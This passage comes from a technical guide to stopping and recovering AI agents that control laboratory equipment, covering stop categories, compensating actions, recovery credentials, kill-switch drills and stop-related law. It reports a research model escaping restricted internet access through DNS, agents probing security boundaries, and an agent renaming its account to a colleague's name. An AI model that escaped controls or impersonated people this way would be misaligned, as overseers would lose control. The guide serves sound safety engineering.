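| Freeze the motion | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 24.9° | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 0.05° | 2.1 s |

The soil figures come from the worst closure during dumping, and the other three columns come from closures while the excavator was swinging its loaded bucket towards the site. Freezing sets the target to the machine's current position while the heavy arm is still moving, so the arm overshoots and the motor drags it back by almost 25 degrees. The planned stop slows the arm along a smooth curve and tips the bucket back to hold the soil. Without this tipping, up to 0.51 cubic metres of soil reached the site.

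Freezing spilled less soil during dumping than the planned stop did, but it strained the machine during a swing. A builder might therefore freeze the bucket and slow the swing gradually, though Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not test that combination. During a planned stop, the arm may travel another 33 degrees, which is about 4.6 metres at a point eight metres from the pivot. If someone is standing in the arm's path, that distance matters more than spilled soil.

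The simulation also paused the excavator while the computer planned the stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds. A real excavator would keep moving and dumping during that time, so it might spill more than 0.33 cubic metres. The system checks for the closure every 10 milliseconds, but the machine would not begin to slow until the stop had been planned. One remedy would be to calculate the next stop continuously while the machine moves, so that one is always ready.

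At the end of the planned stop, the controller holds the arm in place under power, as in a category 2 stop. The stop depends on working software, sensors and hydraulics, so a real excavator would still need a separate emergency stop in case any of them failed.

### Choosing a stop for a given machine

The choice depends mainly on what the machine does without power, which the builder can usually find out by experiment:

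1. List every part that has its own power, such as the pump, heater and stirrer, and decide what state each should be in after a stop. The coating machine had no such state for a pause after a fault, so its pauses closed no valves and left the gas flowing.
2. Cut the power to each part at the worst moment you can safely arrange, with water in place of chemicals or a sandbag in place of a load.
3. If nothing dangerous happens, use category 0.
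4. If the danger comes only from the motion, use category 1. Add a timer that cuts the power even if the controlled stop fails.
5. If the part is dangerous without power even when it is at rest, try to change the hardware first, for example by adding a brake or a spring. If that is impossible, use category 2 with a backup power supply, and keep people out of reach.
6. Measure the longest stopping time with the heaviest load at full speed. Use it to calculate the residual effect and to place guards.

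For some common machines, this might lead to the following choices:

| Machine | Without power | Stop | What must keep its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump | The plunger usually stays where it is | Category 0 | Nothing |
| Heated, stirred vessel | Heating ends, but so do stirring and cooling | Category 0 for the heater only | Stirrer and cooling |
| Robot arm with brakes | The arm may jolt or travel a little before the brakes hold | Category 1 | Motors, until the arm is at rest |
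| Vertical axis without a brake | The load drops | Category 1, after fitting a brake | Motor, until the brake holds |
| Walking robot | The robot falls | Balanced stand, with people at a distance | Motors, sensors and balancing software |

A machine may need two kinds of stop. Someone may press the agent's kill switch because of a suspicious email unrelated to the bench, and a sudden power cut could then needlessly ruin an experiment or drop a load. The kill switch should therefore block the agent and trigger the gentlest stop that is safe for each machine, while the red button should trigger the emergency stop. For the syringe pump, both can halt the plunger.

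## Compensating actions after the stop

Stopping the plunger does not remove what it has already delivered to the vessel. Someone then has to decide whether to cool the mixture, add something to it or leave it alone. A compensating action offsets the effect of an earlier action that can't be withdrawn. Database designers developed the idea in the 1980s, and most of their rules also apply to machines.

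### Sagas and their counter-steps

Some database jobs hold records for so long that shorter jobs have to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga. Each transaction finishes by itself, and other jobs can run in between. If the saga fails partway, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the saga has already done.

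Each step therefore needs a counter-step, and the counter-steps run in reverse order. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write T for a step and C for its counter-step. A failure at the fourth step then gives:

```
T1, T2, T3, T4 (fails), C3, C2, C1
```

The order of compensating actions matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened a valve and then started a pump, the pump must stop before the valve closes, or the pump will push against a closed line.

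The failed transaction, T4, has no counter-step because a database transaction that fails leaves nothing behind. A machine's step can fail halfway, so recovery has to begin with the interrupted step. If someone stops a 2 mL dispense after 1 mL, that 1 mL is already in the vessel, and recovery has to use a measurement of the amount dispensed.

Compensation semantically undoes a transaction's effects while leaving intact any later work that relied on them, according to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990). The result is consistent, but it may differ from what would have happened without the transaction. In an example from *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the record. Neutralising an acid similarly leaves salt, water and some heat.

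A compensating action can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making each one safe to repeat. "Set the cooling bath to 20 °C" is safe to repeat, but "add 5 mL of base" is not, because a retry could bring the total to 10 mL. Giving a target and a ceiling is safer, as in "add base until the pH reaches 7, and at most 5 mL".

arc42's *saga pattern* lists another failure, in which a step that seemed to have timed out succeeds after its compensation, like a charge that arrives after its refund. On the bench, a delayed dispense could reach the pump after a technician has neutralised the vessel. The gate must therefore be closed, and the old lease fenced off, before any recovery begins.

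### What agent systems have tried

In Tallam's five-plane architecture, rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint and runs a counter-action for each outside effect since then. The architecture classifies actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. A bank transfer, for example, would go to a person for approval before it was made. Tallam tested the core of the design, including how it calculates permissions and detects tampering with its records, but reports no test of rollback and lists compensation as an open problem.

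SagaLLM adds a record of how steps depend on each other. For each step, it stores the inputs, the outputs, the counter-action and what the counter-action needs to work. After a failure, it follows the dependencies to find which steps need compensating. This could help on a lab bench where strict reverse order would be wrong. If the agent started the stirrer last, reversing its steps would stop the stirrer first, while the mixture still needed stirring. Chang and Geng report better consistency when plans are disrupted, but their tests are planning problems, such as coordinating a Thanksgiving dinner, and involve no physical actions.

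*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, STRATUS, whose "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of executed actions. STRATUS makes repairs in limited batches and keeps or reverses each batch according to a single severity score for the problem. A laboratory could do something similar by reading the vessel's temperature after every recovery step and stopping if it has risen.

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. People who know the tools record what can undo each tool's actions and give that record a confidence weight, w, between 0 and 1. The last column of this table gives laboratory examples.

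| What the record contains | Score | Example on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Another action exactly undoes this one | w | Opening a valve on an empty line |
| Undoing works only while a condition holds | w while it holds, otherwise 0 | Changing a heater setting, for the first few seconds |
| Another action offsets this one at a loss | w × (1 − loss) | Adding too much acid |
| The action uses something up | 0 | Measuring the only sample in a way that destroys it |
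| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing an order for chemicals |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. If a laboratory set the loss from a wrong dispense at 0.4, every dispense would score at most 0.6, so the pump would never run. The score would be more useful for deciding how long the gate should hold a command or whether a person should approve it.

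Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains among weaker models on airline tasks. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks with POLAR. A simplified saga-style system, which acted first and compensated later, raised the score in 7 combinations. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a gate can lower them by correctly blocking a dangerous action.

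Without such machinery, agents seem to clean up badly. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. One agent needed information from a colleague and renamed its own chat account to that colleague's name. It then sent its question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run ended with the account still renamed, and restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the name back.

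### Which physical effects have a counter-action

None of these tests involved a machine, where some counter-actions don't exist. A builder can sort physical effects into three classes:

| Class | Effect | Counter-action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A valve opens on an empty line | Close it | Nothing |
| Reversible | An arm moves through empty space | Move it back along the same path | Lost time |
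| Offsettable at a cost | A mixture gets too hot | Cool it | Whatever the heat has already changed |
| Offsettable at a cost | Too much acid enters a vessel | Neutralise it | Salt, heat and a larger volume |
| Offsettable at a cost | A solution becomes too concentrated | Dilute it | A larger volume and perhaps a spoiled experiment |
| Final | A saw cuts a part too short | None | A ruined part |
| Final | An instrument uses up the only sample | None | No sample |
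| Final | A robot injures someone | Medical care may limit the harm | The injury |

The table classifies each effect separately because one command can have several. If a command opened a valve between two full vessels, closing the valve reverses its movement but doesn't separate the mixed contents. An effect can also move down the table over time. For example, a mixture left too hot for an hour may lose its product.

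The gate's list should classify each command by the worst effect it could have if nobody noticed for a while. Commands that could have an irreversible effect need the strictest limits and, where practical, a person's approval, because no recovery plan can help afterward.

### Acting on the wrong picture

How well a counter-action works depends on how accurately the system knows the physical state it is trying to correct. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, distinguishes what a system estimates from what it has confirmed. For example, a closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the cup. Similarly, a logged dispense command is weak evidence of what the vessel contains.

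People misread machines too. Perez recounts a 2014 release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms showed high pressure in the equipment, and the staff blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed to be mostly water. Liquid methyl mercaptan was causing the pressure, and its release killed four workers.

A clear case of a harmful action after a successful stop is the Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless taxi, which hit her and braked to a stop. The taxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that it dragged her about 20 feet, and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation that month. In its recall report to the federal safety regulator, Cruise said the software had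 misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

Engineers had programmed the car to pull over after a collision because that is a sensible response in many cases. Here it was disastrous because the car had misjudged what happened. After an unexplained contact, a machine should normally stay still until a person has checked what happened. A laboratory should apply the same rule to automatic routines that run after a fault, such as a pump rinsing its tubing or a robot arm returning to its home position.

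### Room and time for the counter-action

Every counter-action is also a command and can itself break limits. Neutralising an acid releases heat, so adding the base too quickly could make the mixture boil. Rapid cooling can crack hot glass. The gate may also block the remedy, because a vessel that has reached its dose limit can't receive anything more, including solvent to dilute what was added by mistake. The builder should set a separate recovery allowance for each vessel in advance. Switching off the dose limit in an emergency would remove the protection when people are most likely to make another mistake.

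There must also be enough time:

```
time to notice + time to decide + time for the remedy to work < time until harm
```

Suppose a mixture at 50 °C is warming by 2 °C per minute and boils at 78 °C, so it will boil in 14 minutes. If the technician needs 3 minutes to arrive and the cooling needs 2 minutes to take effect, 9 minutes remain for a decision. At 15 °C per minute, the mixture would boil in under 2 minutes, before the technician arrived. Only a built-in response, such as automatic cooling or a relief valve, could help.

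### A credential the agent never had

By the time recovery begins, the kill switch has revoked the agent's credentials, and the switch's stop credential does not permit corrective actions. If nobody prepared for this, a technician may understand the problem but lack permission to fix it.

Tallam's architecture treats permission to take an action as implicit permission to compensate for it. This works for a refund, but it leaves open who may take the compensating action after a stop. If the agent holds that permission, either the kill switch revokes it with the agent's other permissions, so the agent cannot compensate, or the stopped agent can still operate the equipment through actions labeled as recovery.

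The better arrangement is a separate recovery credential that the agent has never held:

- The laboratory stores it where neither the agent nor its program can read it.
- A trained person opens it with their own login, and it expires after perhaps half an hour.
- It permits only the listed recovery actions for that equipment, within the recovery allowance.
- Its holder takes the newest lease on the device.

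Restoring an agent's checkpoint can bring back a permission the agent used to have, but not one it never had. At least two people also need to be able to use the credential for compensating actions, because the only trained person may be on a plane when a vessel overheats.

American workplace law contains a similar exception. A court may order people out of a workplace that poses an imminent danger, but Perez notes that the order cannot exclude those needed to shut the operation down "in a safe and orderly manner".

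### Safe states that need someone to keep working

In an orderly shutdown of a process plant, trained operators follow a written sequence. For a reactor, this might mean stopping the feed, keeping the stirring and cooling on until the reaction has died down, lowering the pressure, and only then closing the remaining valves and cutting the power. An automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment back up the operators, and each layer covers failures that the others may miss.

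For much of that sequence the plant is safer than before, but it still needs cooling to keep the reactor from heating up again. An aircraft in flight also has to keep operating until it lands. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect in March 2019, they let planes already in the air continue to their soonest planned landing.

Such a state becomes dangerous if someone later mistakes it for a finished stop. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Perez explains that the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running,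 the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Everyone who stopped something that night had a good reason to. The train's safety depended on an engine that looked like part of the problem. The same mistake can happen in a laboratory, where a colleague who finds an abandoned experiment may see "stopped" on the screen and turn off a cooling pump that is still needed.

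The best protection is to reach a state that stays safe without further action, such as a cooled vessel or a train held by enough hand brakes. Until then, the equipment needs a label listing what must keep running, who is responsible for it and when it can be switched off. It also needs an alarm that still works if the bench loses power. After the accident, Canada's regulators similarly forbade railways to leave a locomotive unattended on a main track when it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

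### Letting an AI propose the recovery

After a stop at night, an AI system might work out a remedy faster than a tired technician. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested a way to use such proposals without trusting them. Their system handles faults in process plants, such as a blocked pipe or a weak pump:

1. Ordinary monitoring software detects and identifies the fault.
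2. One language model chooses a state for the plant to reach, using a database of its equipment and rules.
3. Another model proposes the valve, pump or temperature settings to get there.
4. A simulation of the plant carries out the proposal.
5. Fixed rules check whether the simulated plant reached the target without breaking an interlock or a limit.
6. If the proposal fails, the models receive the reason and try again. If none passes in time, a separate safety system takes over.

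Nothing moves in the plant until a proposal has passed. The tests used two simulated plants. For the reactor, a run counted as a failure if the fallback took over, even if the plant stayed safe.

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-tank mixing unit | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 33 and 41 seconds |
| Cooled reactor | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 52 and 43 seconds |

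Some of the remedies resembled what a good operator would do. When deposits in the reactor made its cooling less effective, the accepted plan reduced the inflow, so the reaction produced less heat. The plant made less product but remained stable.

In the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but its errors included switching on extra equipment, notably a main pump that the fault had already weakened. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the model to the equipment that the chosen recovery path allows. Feedback didn't always help. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs, and none of the runs that needed a second attempt recovered.

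Both models are small and old, and a current one would probably propose better plans. The simulation could still check a remedy only against faults that someone has modelled, which is the main limitation. The study also assumed that the monitoring software had located the fault correctly. If a technician had filled the syringe with the wrong liquid, the simulation might approve a remedy for the wrong mixture.

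An AI may propose a recovery, but it should not hold the credential needed to carry it out. A trained person should release each step after it passes a simulation and a check against fixed rules. That person should see the measurements before the proposal, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. The proposal should come from a system separate from the stopped agent.

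Compensating actions should not wait for a person when the harm would occur before that person could respond. A 50-second delay is acceptable for a slowly warming vessel but too long for a trapped hand. The fastest responses should be simple and fixed in advance, such as turning the cooling to full when the temperature passes a set value.

### Two millilitres too much

Suppose the recipe calls for 10 mL of a reagent in 40 mL of solvent at 50 °C, and the agent adds another 2 mL of the reagent. The ceiling on each command has kept the mistake small, but the dispense finished before the technician pressed the switch. A reasonable order of work would be:

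1. Keep the agent blocked, empty the queue and check on the scale that nothing more is flowing.
2. Turn off the heater, but leave the stirrer and the cooling on.
3. Watch the temperature for a minute. If it keeps rising with the heater off, the reaction is producing its own heat. Turn the cooling to full, move people away and call for emergency help. Don't add anything.
4. If the temperature is steady or falling, find out what went in. Compare the scale with the log, and read the label on the syringe.
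5. Open the recovery credential and take over the lease on the pump.
6. Cool the mixture until adding solvent is safe.
7. Decide with someone who knows the chemistry whether to dilute the mixture, neutralise it or leave it alone. Add any remedy in small portions, and read the temperature after each one.
8. Record the mistake and the remedy as separate events, and label the vessel. Release the stop only after finding out why the agent sent the command.

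Drawing 2 mL back into the syringe would barely help, because the reagent has already mixed with everything else and those 2 mL would contain less than half a millilitre of it. Restoring the recipe's proportions takes 8 mL of solvent, and the vessel needs room for 60 mL in all. With a ceiling of 2 mL per command, adding the solvent takes four more commands to a pump that has just dispensed the wrong amount.

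Even then, the vessel's contents would not match the recipe. Some of the extra reagent has already reacted, and neither solvent nor cooling will reverse the reaction. Any vapour that escaped cannot be recovered, and the sample may be useless for the original experiment. Readings taken after the extra 2 mL was added may also have been shared. If another agent has used one to plan tomorrow's run, somebody has to find and correct that run too.

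## Testing that the switch works

Few organisations have tested whether they can stop a running agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast that 60% would lack one. Some of the untested switches would probably work, but their owners can't tell which.

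### What "verified" can mean

A supplier who calls a kill switch "verified" may have any of four kinds of evidence in mind.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The gate's rules never allow a forbidden action, whatever the order of events | Whether the running program follows those rules, and whether every action reaches the gate |
| Conformance test | The builders built what they designed | Whether the design suits the real equipment |
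| Measurement with an open result | How a system behaves where nobody could be sure beforehand | Other versions and other conditions |
| Live drill | Whether this switch stops this machine, with its actual cables and staff | Anything that nobody tried, and every later change |

A proof covers a mathematical model, so someone must still show that the running program matches the model. SoundGate's core logic has such a proof. Khan ran the same 12 million operations through the model and the program and found no difference in their answers. Khan calls this evidence that the two match, which is weaker than a proof. The proof also assumes that a recorded approval came from the operator.

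D'Agati and colleagues reported zero failures for checks inside the controller. The design already ruled out such failures, so these were conformance tests. They are worth running, but repeating them a thousand times adds little.

Each of the six frameworks could have passed or failed Khan's tests, and each result was reproduced in at least three separate environments. Khan set the criteria in advance. A laboratory should also write down its limits before a drill, because it is easy to decide after a 1.4-second stop that 1.5 seconds was always acceptable.

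### Looking for a way around the gate

None of this evidence establishes complete mediation, meaning that every command passes through the gate. The proof assumes it, the conformance tests send their own commands through the gate, and a drill covers only the routes someone thought to try.

In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training contacted an outside chatbot even though OpenAI had restricted its internet access. The model got through using DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* attributes the gap to a settings error. A test that covered only the blocked routes would have missed the DNS route.

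The search is easier when there are fewer routes. Raj explains that OpenAI's research programs are scattered and change often, while the software that runs the models has a few uniform code paths. OpenAI therefore put Control Room's check in that software. According to The Insider, it also continually looks for models running outside the system.

For a laboratory, the most useful test is to turn the gate off and try to move the pump. Someone logs in as the agent and tries the USB port, the manufacturer's app, the scheduler and every other connection on the list. If the plunger moves, the switch does not cover that route. Khan also supplies a program that scans source code for actions that bypass the gate, but scanning source code cannot detect a forgotten cable.

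A capable agent can help search for routes around the switch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A laboratory could give an agent a similar task for an afternoon, with water in the syringe and the bench cut off from every other network. If the agent finds a route, the switch has failed the test, but even if it finds none, a stronger model might find one next year.

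### The drill

In this drill, the example pump delivers at most 2 mL per command and holds at most one waiting command. Commands expire after 3 seconds.

1. Fill the syringe with water, put an empty vessel on the scale, and write down the pass limits.
2. Run steps 4 to 7 once without pressing the switch. Every dose should arrive in full, and the gate should accept the test requests. Without this control, a gate that refuses everything would pass.
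3. Empty the vessel and start recording.
4. Start a 2 mL dispense at full speed, which lasts 12 seconds.
5. Submit a second dispense, so that it waits in the queue.
6. Start a sub-agent. It and its parent each ask the gate ten times a second to switch an indicator lamp, while another computer keeps trying a copy of the agent's credential on each outside service.
7. Schedule a third dispense for five minutes later.
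8. Press the switch about 4 seconds into the first dispense.
9. Record when the gate last accepted a request, when a service last accepted a credential, when the lease became free, when the plunger came to rest, and when the scale last changed.
10. Keep recording until the scheduled dispense is overdue and the agent's longest token should have expired.

A script running under the agent's account should carry out steps 4 to 7. This saves time and keeps the model out of the test, because a cooperative model might stop by itself and hide a broken switch. The first dispense has to last longer than the maximum acceptable stopping time. If it lasted only a second, the plunger would stop within that limit even with the switch unplugged.

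The five events happen on different machines, whose clocks may disagree. Filming the button, the plunger and the scale's display with one camera avoids this problem for the physical events. The log shows only that the gate closed between the last request it accepted and the first one it refused, so the time of the first refusal is safer to report.

Status messages don't count as evidence that work has stopped. Sanjeet (2025) reported on a Microsoft forum that a background job in Azure's OpenAI service was marked as cancelled, then a few minutes later as completed, with its full result. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. According to the documentation for OpenClaw, a program for running agents, silence does not prove that the agent's turn has finished either.

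Next, repeat the drill with something broken:

- **Network cut.** Unplug the laboratory's network during the first dispense. The pump has to stop when its renewals run out. The scale needs its own cable to the recorder.
- **Gate down.** End the gate program during the first dispense. In one run, press the pump's emergency stop within a second, before the expiry can act, to check that the button works without the gate. In another, press the kill switch first, then restart the gate and check that it still refuses the agent.
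- **Agent restarting.** Press the switch while the supervisor program is relaunching the agent, and later restore the agent from a checkpoint. The gate should refuse every copy.

The limits below are examples, and a real laboratory should calculate its own from the harm it has to prevent. Times in the last column are counted from when the network or gate fails, because the renewals end then whether or not anyone presses the switch. The middle column applies to runs with a restarting agent.

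| Measurement | Everything working | Network cut or gate down |
|---|---|---|
| Last request the gate accepts | 0.2 s | 1 s |
| Plunger at rest | 1 s | 3 s |
| Last change on the scale | 2 s | 4 s |
| Water delivered after the clock starts | 0.25 mL | 0.6 mL |
| Last credential that works outside | 60 s | 5 minutes |
| Lease released | After the scale has been steady for 5 s | After a person has checked the pump |
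| Queued and scheduled dispenses | Never start | Never start |

Two of these limits are hard to meet when the network fails. If the queue runs on a computer wired directly to the pump, it may still send its waiting command, which would run for up to 3 seconds before expiring and add another 0.5 mL. The switch also cannot reach the issuer to revoke the credentials, and until they are revoked, someone elsewhere with a copied refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. The five-minute limit therefore depends on a person revoking the credentials from a phone.

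### Why the slowest time counts

Suppose the plunger stops in 0.4 seconds in each of nine runs and takes 6 seconds in the tenth. The average is 0.96 seconds, which would pass a one-second limit, even though the tenth run put 1 mL into the vessel. A single slow stop can injure a person with a hand near a machine, so the laboratory should judge the switch by its worst run and find out why that run was slow.

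The slowest part matters for the same reason. Even if a gate refuses requests within a microsecond, a plunger may need another second to stop moving. The lease is the exception, because the danger is releasing it too early.

A few clean runs say little about rare failures. If a switch fails in a fraction p of presses, then:

```
chance of n clean runs in a row = (1 − p)^n
```

A switch that fails one time in ten has a 4% chance of passing 30 runs in a row, so 30 clean runs are fair evidence against a failure rate that high. Similar evidence against a rate of one in a hundred requires about 300 clean runs. Those 300 runs take less than two hours at 20 seconds each if they skip the long wait for tokens to expire, plus the time to refill the syringe. The script should vary when it presses the switch, because some failures occur only when a waiting command is leaving the queue.

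Some drills should begin with an alarm, because a drill that began with someone pressing the button would have missed the failure in OpenAI's September incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

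The laboratory should repeat the short version after every change to the gate, the pump's firmware, the credentials or the agent program.

### What published stopping times cover

Published times are hard to compare because their clocks start and stop at different events.

OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In the company's fuller wording, quoted by NDTV, the 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction to stop a job. In September, hours passed between the alert and that instruction. According to The Insider, OpenAI has since shortened that delay by letting the monitor, itself a model, send the instruction directly.

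The system stores authorizations so that the engines don't have to check every request, and this design sets the 35-second maximum. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no count of how often it has used the system or how often a false alert stopped a job.

For comparison, the table also includes times from systems described earlier and from the shutdown of a whole model. In June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

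| System | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | At most 35 s | The service receives the order | The job gets no more model output |
| OpenAI's run in September | About 2.5 hours | The alert | Someone shuts the run down |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90 minutes allowed | The government's demand | The deadline for withdrawal |
| Microsoft's Entra | Up to 15 minutes | An administrator disables an account | Services reject its tokens |
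| Mirror-coating machine | About 30 s | The abort command | The machine completes its shutdown |
| Walking robot | 0.5 to 1.3 s | The robot loses communication | The robot stands still |

Only the last two clocks run until a machine reaches its resting state. A laboratory that bought a switch with a promised time of 35 seconds would still have to add the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do, and the time the pump takes to reach its resting state afterwards.

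Systems also differ in what happens when the stopping system itself fails. If Control Room goes down, the engines deny all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models at the November announcement, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. At the other extreme, OpenClaw relies by default on a 48-hour limit for each attempt, which limits how long a forgotten run can last but is no use as a stop.

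### What the law asks a builder to show

Europe's main rule, Article 14 of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". For a system that drives a machine, a log showing that the model stopped producing output would hardly demonstrate that the system reached a safe state. Perez finds that provisions of this kind rarely specify what a safe state is, how to handle a system that resists, or who is responsible if a stop comes too late.

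Article 14 does not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure, employment and education.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

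The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, because the dates when the rules start to apply no longer depend on when technical standards appear. A system already on the market by its start date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The Machinery Regulation, which requires guards and automatic stops, applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add equivalent AI requirements, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, EUROGIP notes, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. Many of those standards are still unfinished.

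The example laboratory may have no duty under these AI rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the term "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. An agent that chooses volumes for a pump probably doesn't qualify, while one that controls emergency cooling might.

In the United States, the duties are still proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). ITPro reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and that on 24 September Tom Kean Jr. introduced a separate House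 bill with the same name. Congress had passed no law for stopping AI when Perez completed the survey of legal instruments in October.

California has not created a duty either. The Indian Express reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2026 executive order set up an expert panel to draft a safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems.

Perez's forty instruments come from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Even the seven with binding requirements to stop don't fully specify how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where a halt is possible, and would give authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence behind a stop. A laboratory can prepare for such rules by keeping its raw drill recordings, the limits it wrote down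 beforehand, and the version of every program and device in the test. An inspector could then check the result instead of relying on the laboratory's statement that the test was passed.

### Who may restart the agent, and on what evidence

The law gives so little guidance that the organisation has to write its own rule for restarting. Two cases from 2026 show different kinds of evidence for a restart.

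Anthropic restored its models in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government had objected to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, so Anthropic first trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block it. Perez regards this staged return as a template that most stop provisions lack. The evidence for restoring the model addressed the reason for the stop but showed little about other ways around the safeguards.

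After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code while it strengthened its research environments. The Insider reports that the DNS incident led to a second pause, and that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Removing the connection is stronger evidence that the models cannot reach outside systems than closing one gap, because it does not depend on having found every other gap.

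For the pump, the administrator who releases the stop should not be the person whose experiment is waiting. Before releasing it, the administrator needs evidence of four things:

- **The cause.** Someone can explain why the agent sent the command. If nobody can, the agent may return only to work in which a repeat would do no harm, such as reading data.
- **The bench.** A person has looked at the vessel, the syringe and the pump, and their state matches the records.
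- **The leftovers.** No queued command, scheduled job or old credential survives from before the stop. The agent gets new credentials, and it plans again from current readings.
- **The repair.** With water in the syringe, the gate refuses the command that caused the trouble. If the repair changed the gate or anything beyond it, the full drill passes again.

The agent can then return in steps. It might spend a day only reading data, then start dispensing, with a person approving each series, and later work unattended. OpenAI uses a similar sequence for its models, which must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. Resetting the pump's emergency stop should remain a separate action that restores the pump's power without restoring the agent's access.

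Strict rules for restarting can discourage people from pressing the switch. If every press means losing two days of work, a technician with a vague suspicion will wait to be more certain while the pump keeps running. A press with a known and harmless cause, such as a drill or a misread label, should allow a quicker restart. The administrator on duty could check the bench and the leftovers and release the stop within ten minutes. A press prompted by an unexplained command from the agent should never qualify for this quicker restart, however small the volume was.
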